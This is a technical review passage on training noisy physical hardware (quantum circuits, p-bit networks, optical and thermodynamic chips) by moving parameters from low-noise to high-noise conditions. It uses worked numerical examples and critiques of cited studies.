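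Building the surrogate can still require a quantum computer. The measurements are usually simple for starts near zero, but they may need sophisticated circuits around an arbitrary solution, and Mhiri and colleagues leave open whether a surrogate is then better than ordinary training on the device. According to Puig, Casas and colleagues, a surrogate typically needs an amount of quantum hardware time comparable to ordinary training, but the experimenter can collect the data at the beginning. Training then doesn't have to wait for the device at every update, and drift in the device's errors matters less.

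A trained circuit can also be useful even if an ordinary computer did all the training. The circuits that Lerch and colleagues studied have a loss that is easy to calculate classically, so they could train 150 qubits. But researchers believe that producing new samples from such circuits is, in some cases, beyond ordinary computers. The quantum device would then be needed only to run the finished circuit.

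## Training at low noise, then fine-tuning at high noise

If noise or heat makes a device hard to train, we can get a warm start by training it while the noise is weak, then keep the parameters and continue at the stronger level. This low-to-high-noise transfer can save us the search for a solution. Whether it also gives us a usable slope depends on how the noise changes the landscape. It does in one of the models from earlier sections but not in another.

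### The procedure

1. Choose a noise level at which the slopes are easy to measure, and train there from an ordinary start.
2. Raise the noise and keep the parameters.
3. Retrain at the new level until the loss stops falling.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the noise reaches the level at which the device will run.

The simplest version goes straight from the lowest noise level to the highest. Some experiments also skip the retraining and run the low-noise parameters on the noisy device.

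The low-noise stage is easiest to arrange on p-bit hardware, where the inverse temperature β is often adjustable. For an optical chip, this stage usually runs in a digital model of the chip. On a quantum processor, noise is easier to add than to remove, so experimenters need a less noisy processor or a simulation on an ordinary computer, and not every large circuit can be simulated.

Liu and colleagues followed the same pattern when they copied angles from a small quantum problem to a larger one, but in their case the problem gets harder while the noise stays the same. The analogy is useful, but it doesn't show whether trained parameters still work when the noise increases.

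### A circuit with depolarising noise

Global depolarising noise multiplies every slope by (1 − p)ᴸ, where p is the error probability per layer and L is the number of layers. It shrinks all differences in loss by the same factor, so the best angles are the same at every noise level.

Suppose a circuit has 1,000 layers and 1,000 angles, and a typical slope would be 1 without noise. At p = 0.0001, noise reduces the slope to 0.90, and one or two readings are enough to detect it. At p = 0.01, noise reduces it to 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, and each slope takes about 5 × 10⁸ readings. At a million readings per second, one update of all the angles would take six days, and a hundred updates would take 1.7 years. Transferring angles trained at p = 0.0001 avoids this work, because the best angles at that noise level are also the best at p = 0.01.

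Fine-tuning then has almost nothing left to correct, and the noise makes the remaining slope too small to measure in practice. Suppose low-noise training left one angle 0.01 radians from its best value, and the noiseless loss varies with this angle as −cos θ. At p = 0.01, the slope is 4.3 × 10⁻⁷. Detecting it takes about 5 × 10¹² readings, or two months, and correcting the angle would lower the loss by only 2 × 10⁻⁹. Raising the noise in smaller steps doesn't help, because the slope at the final level depends only on the angles and the noise at that level.

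Fine-tuning is more useful if the noise also moves the minimum. Suppose the device rotates a qubit 0.1 radians too far, so that the loss is

−f × cos(θ + 0.1),

where f is the flattening factor. An angle trained on a perfect device now lies 0.1 radians from the minimum. If f is 0.5, the slope there is 0.05, and about 400 readings can detect it. If f is 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, the same correction takes about 5 × 10¹⁰ readings, or 15 hours for this one slope. Fine-tuning can correct a distorted landscape as long as the noise hasn't also flattened it too much.

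### A chain of thermal units

Heat flattens the landscape of a chain of p-bits differently, because training adjusts the couplings, and strong couplings can counteract the heat. In the ten-link chain at temperature 1, the correlation between the two ends is about 10⁻¹⁰ with couplings of 0.1 and 0.066 with couplings of 1. The hot landscape therefore has usable slopes only where the couplings are strong.

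Suppose we want a correlation of 0.5 at temperature 1, and all ten couplings start at J = 0.1. By the covariance rule, the slope for one coupling is β times the covariance

tanh⁹(βJ) × (1 − tanh²(βJ)).

The factor β also multiplies the sampling error, so the number of independent samples needed to detect the slope is about one divided by the square of the covariance. If we train from scratch at temperature 1, detecting a single slope takes about 10¹⁸ samples, or 34 years at a billion samples per second.

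At temperature 0.1, the same couplings give βJ = 1, and estimating a slope takes only about 760 samples. Training at this temperature raises the couplings to 0.168, which gives the target correlation of 0.5. The result of then heating the chain depends on the size of the steps.

Doubling the temperature to 0.2 lowers the correlation to 0.023, so one slope takes about 3,100 samples, which is still practical. Retraining then raises the couplings to 0.336 and restores the correlation to 0.5. Each further doubling takes the same number of samples per slope. If we instead jump from 0.1 straight to 1, the correlation falls to about 10⁻⁸, and one slope takes about 10¹⁴ samples, or 30 hours. This is ten thousand times better than training from scratch, but the chain is still on a very flat part of the landscape.

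With small steps, the couplings reach 1.68 at temperature 1. If the hardware limits their strength to 1, they reach that limit at a temperature of about 0.6, and retraining can't compensate for any further heating. The correlation then falls to 0.066 at temperature 1, 0.0004 at temperature 2 and about 10⁻¹⁰ at temperature 10.

We could also skip retraining in this chain. Equilibrium averages depend only on βJ, so multiplying every coupling by ten when the temperature rises tenfold reproduces the cold network's averages exactly. Retraining becomes useful when the hardware can't scale every coupling by the same factor. Suppose one link can't exceed 0.5, while the other nine can go up to 3. Scaling each coupling as far as its limit allows gives a correlation of 0.25 at temperature 1. Retraining can strengthen the other nine links to compensate for the weak one, which raises the correlation to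 0.44.

Transfer does not change the loss landscape at high temperature or strong noise in either model. It works in the chain because the high-temperature landscape has a steep region, and gradual heating keeps the couplings inside it. Under strong depolarising noise, the landscape has no steep region for transfer to reach.

### Why annealing runs the other way

Annealing is a standard way to use the same kind of hardware. *Accelerating Distributed Digital Ising Machines* (2026) describes the usual schedule for finding the lowest-energy configuration of a p-bit network. Sampling begins at a high temperature, where the network can leave local minima, and the temperature then falls until the network settles.

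Under the p-bit rule, the network needs heat so that units can flip against their inputs often enough to escape poor configurations. Suppose a unit has an input of 5, which favours +1, but the network can reach a better configuration only if this unit first flips to −1. At temperature 5, the unit takes the state −1 in about one update in eight. At temperature 0.5, this happens in about one update in 500 million, so a network that starts cold can stay trapped for a very long time.

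In annealing, the couplings define the problem and stay fixed while the units change state, and the final configuration is the answer. In low-to-high-noise transfer, we search for the couplings themselves, so we need the output to respond when we change them. Heat helps the units move between configurations, but it also weakens this response.

Training the couplings first at low temperature and then at high temperature can be combined with annealing the units from hot to cold. A cold network may take a long time to reach equilibrium, so during the low-temperature stage of training we may have to anneal the units before each measurement of a slope.

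Starting with cold training also has two disadvantages. If the network is too cold, the units saturate and the slopes become small again, so the best starting temperature is moderate. Gradient descent can also settle in a poor local minimum of the loss. Heating the device later makes its units fluctuate more but doesn't necessarily move the couplings out of that minimum. If the best solution at high temperature is far from the best one at low temperature, small steps may follow the wrong solution, as they did when two energy levels crossed in the quantum Ising chain.

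### Learning from cold data before hot data

*Deep Machine Learning Reconstructing Lattice Topology with Strong Thermal Fluctuations* (2022) made the most direct comparison between transfer and training from scratch. A digital neural network had to work out which pairs of spins were linked in a system of 12 interacting spins, using a record of how the spins' average states changed over time.

The neural network first trained on records from temperature 0.1, then on records from higher temperatures up to 100. A second network trained on temperature-100 records from the start. Its accuracy stalled for about 10,000 passes through the training data and ended below the fine-tuned network's. The paper calls the stall a barren plateau and attributes it to vanishing gradients.

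This is good evidence that cold data can help a network learn from hot data, but weaker evidence for a barren plateau. The experiment tracked accuracy, not gradient size, and always used 12 spins, so we can't tell whether the gradients shrink exponentially as the system grows.

The heat was also in the data, not in the device being trained. The neural network ran on an ordinary computer, which can calculate small slopes without sampling error, so the experiment doesn't test whether transfer helps when we have to measure slopes on a hot physical network.

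A later study of the same task shows how weak the signal in hot data can be. In Zhu, Qiao and Ran (2026), in *Out-of-distribution Neural Inference in Dynamical Ising Models*, the average state m of each spin follows the equation

rate of change of m = −m + tanh(βJ × sum of the linked spins' average states).

With J = 1 and a temperature of 100, a linked spin that starts at +1 adds at most about 0.004 to its neighbour's average, roughly a hundredth of its effect at temperature 1. The signal therefore weakens in proportion to the temperature increase, not exponentially. The records are numerical solutions of the equation, so they contain no random scatter to hide the small difference.

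Zhu and colleagues trained five types of neural network on 35,000 records from temperature 1 and tested them, without retraining, at temperatures from 0.05 to 100. The best type, a transformer, classified about 90% of the pairs correctly at temperature 1 and about 75% at 0.05. At high temperatures, all five scored below the 62.1% that a program would get by always answering "no link", since 25 of the 66 possible pairs are linked.

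The networks trained at temperature 1 failed on much hotter data, so the retraining step looks essential. But Zhu and colleagues didn't try fine-tuning those networks or training them on hot data from the start, so these results don't show how well either would have worked.

They also suggest another explanation for a stall in accuracy. One of the five types, a three-layer convolutional network, scored about 63% on cold data while predicting only about three links instead of 25. It had mostly learned to answer "no link", which is the more common answer. A network trained on hot data from the start could learn to do the same early on, because the frequency of links is much easier to learn than their faint effect on the spins. Its accuracy would then stall without the exponentially small slopes of a barren plateau.

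### From a noiseless model to a thermal computer

Researchers more often train in a noiseless digital model and then move the parameters to a noisy device. Whitelam's approach was similar: he trained a thermodynamic computer on noiseless paths, then ran it with thermal noise. It classified handwritten digits with 92.0% accuracy, compared with 97.3% for the digital neural network it imitated.

Whitelam's method needs no gradual heating, because for a fixed path the temperature only rescales the slopes. The result shows that noiseless examples can train a computer that works under thermal noise. It doesn't show that they help training escape a plateau, because this loss doesn't flatten exponentially and Whitelam didn't compare his method with training on the computer's own noisy output.

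The gap between 92.0% and 97.3% may have little to do with heat. In *A Constrained Kuramoto Gradient-Flow System Can Perform High-Accuracy Finite-Time Inference*, Cheng and Lin trained a network of 74 oscillators with a similar method, entirely at zero temperature. Training on the prescribed paths gave 89.1% accuracy on handwritten digits. They then let the network follow its own motion and trained it on the final output as well, which raised accuracy to 96.7%. Continuing to train on the paths alone gave almost no improvement.

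The network had learned from the paths how to move from the correct position at each moment. Once it ran by itself, small errors carried it to positions it hadn't trained on, and the errors built up. The second stage corrected this. It's a good example of fine-tuning a transferred solution, but the training target changed between the stages, not the noise.

Cheng and Lin then heated the trained network without retraining it. At kT = 1, its accuracy in a single run fell from 96.7% to 82.2%. Averaging ten runs raised it to within 0.6 percentage points of the cold result. The network still had most of what it had learned, but noise often hid this in a single run. Retraining at kT = 1 might have improved single-run accuracy, and comparing the retrained network with one trained from scratch at that temperature would have tested transfer directly.

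*Thermodynamic Networks* doesn't provide this test either, because its model leaves out thermal fluctuations.

### Fine-tuning optical chips

Optical neural networks compute with light, and designers usually train them in a digital model because calculating gradients on the chip is difficult. *In situ fine-tuning of in silico trained Optical Neural Networks* (Kosmella, Stabile and Sanders, 2025) examines what happens when the noise level in the digital model is wrong.

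Suppose the model assumes noise of strength s₀, but the chip has noise of strength s. Training in the model ends at weights where the slope is zero for s₀. At the chip's noise level, the slope at those weights is approximately

(s − s₀) × D,

where D is the rate at which the slope changes as the noise increases. We can calculate D in the digital model. The chip then only has to try different distances along this one direction, both forwards and backwards, and report which gives the lowest loss. Each step takes two measurements of the loss, however many weights the network has.

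Kosmella and colleagues proved that this improves the weights if the difference between s and s₀ is small enough, the steps are small and the chip averages enough readings. They work out the condition for a linear network with noise added to its inputs. If the correct output is half of a single input and the inputs have a variance of 1, the condition is

|s − s₀| < 1 + s₀².

With s₀ = 0.1, training gives a weight of 0.495. If the chip's noise is 0.8, the best weight is 0.305, and moving to it reduces the loss from 0.157 to 0.098. Kosmella and colleagues say that the guarantee extends to models trained with no noise. But in this example D is zero when s₀ is zero, so the model must be trained with at least a little noise to provide a direction.

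Whether parameters should grow or shrink as noise increases depends on where the noise enters. Here, stronger noise calls for a smaller weight, because a large weight amplifies noise already in the input. The hot chain needed stronger couplings instead, since these help a unit follow its neighbour despite its own fluctuations.

In a simulation, the method improved a five-layer digit classifier's accuracy by up to 28% (relative) over the same weights without fine-tuning. This shows that correcting a mismatch between model and chip helps, but it isn't evidence of escape from a plateau. In the linear example, the slope at the transferred weight is 0.62, which is easy to measure. The theorem doesn't limit how many readings the chip may need.

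Noise-aware training instead adds realistic noise to the digital model from the start. According to Kosmella and colleagues, some versions use a noise-free network to guide a noisy one, and others train directly on noisy hardware. They recommend assuming slightly more noise than expected, because this widens the range over which their guarantee holds, but warn that far too much noise makes training worse. So there may be little reason to start at the lowest possible noise level when slopes are still easy to measure.

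In *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training*, Ranjan, Thakral and Sehgal (2026) simulated a larger optical network with 1,796 adjustable weights. A digital model of the network classified 97.45% of handwritten digits correctly. They copied its weights to a simulated chip with light losses, manufacturing errors and heat leaking between components. After 500 steps of fine-tuning, the simulated chip's accuracy was 94.49%.

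The fine-tuning changes all the weights at once, each by a small amount in a random direction, and measures the loss. It then measures the loss again with every change made in the opposite direction. The difference between these two measurements gives a rough estimate of every slope. Estimating the slopes one at a time would take 3,592 measurements.

This makes each estimate very noisy. The estimate for one weight contains its true slope plus random contributions from the other 1,795. If all the slopes are about the same size, the gradient signal-to-noise ratio for a single weight is

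1 / √1,795 ≈ 0.024.

Such a low ratio comes from changing all the weights together and would be the same on a steep landscape, so it isn't a sign of a plateau. The errors partly average out over many updates.

Unlike thermal fluctuation, a manufacturing error stays the same from one run to the next, so new weights can compensate for it, much as a new angle compensates for a gate that always rotates too far. In a separate test, Ranjan and colleagues programmed one component of the chip to perform 500 random operations. Fine-tuning raised the average match with the intended operation from 0.899 to 0.920, where 1 is perfect. They attribute the remaining error to how slowly this kind of search converges. The accuracies are for the fine-tuned chip and its digital model, so we can't use them to judge how well training from random weights on the imperfect chip would have worked.

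### Running trained networks on hot hardware

In *Correspondence Between Ising Machines and Neural Networks*, Moore (2025) transfers a digital network to hot p-bits without further training. The method works because a unit in many neural networks computes tanh of a weighted sum, and the average state of a p-bit is tanh of β times a weighted sum. We can therefore train an ordinary network and copy its weights to the couplings of a p-bit network.

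The main difficulty is that p-bit couplings work in both directions, so the output units also affect the hidden units, which doesn't happen in the digital network. Moore weakens this feedback by multiplying the output layer's weights by a small number δ. This has the same effect as making the output layer hotter than the rest, so its averages shrink towards zero. Their signs stay correct, and a yes-or-no answer depends only on the sign.

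Moore proved that this always works for a well-trained network with one hidden layer, provided δ is small enough. In one test, networks with four hidden units multiplied pairs of two-bit numbers. Each of the 16 possible inputs gave one average for each of the four output units, and a network counted as correct only if all 64 averages had the right sign. In one trained network, the weakest average peaked at 0.19, when δ was 0.14. In another, it reached 0.23 when δ was 0.19. The output units disturbed the hidden ones when δ was larger, and the averages were harder to distinguish from zero when it was smaller.

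The second network also gave correct answers at moderate temperatures but made errors at very low ones. At low temperature, the units respond almost like switches, whereas the digital network had learned to use the gradual tanh response. This is another reason not to assume that colder is always better. Moore didn't train any network on the hot hardware or measure its slopes, so the test doesn't show whether heat creates a plateau.

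### The cost of averaging

A network that gives its answer as the sign of an average has to run long enough for the sign to become clear. If the average is m and each reading is +1 or −1, reducing the chance of a wrong sign to one in a thousand takes about

9.5 × (1 − m²) / m²

independent readings. The table applies this formula to the earlier examples.

| System | Average output | Readings for one answer |
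|---|---|---|
| Ten-link chain at temperature 1, couplings of 1.68 | 0.5 | 29 |
| Moore's first network, weakest output | 0.19 | 250 |
| Ten-link chain at temperature 1, couplings of 1 | 0.066 | 2,200 |
| 1,000-layer circuit, depolarising noise of 0.01, noiseless output of 1 | 0.000043 | 5 × 10⁹ |

This overhead arises every time we use the network, even if we trained it entirely on a noiseless computer. In the chain, retraining can reduce the overhead because stronger couplings make the output larger. Under depolarising noise, retraining can't reduce it because the angles are already the best ones.

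The readings also have to be independent. If a device changes slowly, successive readings are correlated and the answer takes longer. The oscillator network needed ten full runs to recover most of the accuracy it had when cold. That takes about ten times the running time and energy on a single device, or ten devices running in parallel.

In Moore's method, the output shrinks roughly in proportion to δ when δ is small, so making δ ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many readings. Each additional layer needs another factor of δ. With ten layers of weights and δ = 0.14, the couplings into the last layer would be about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of their original strength. Moore notes that this scaling also distorts the responses of the middle layers, so the p-bits no longer closely match a deep tanh network. For deep networks, Moore instead proves that a version with switch-like units works at low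 temperature.
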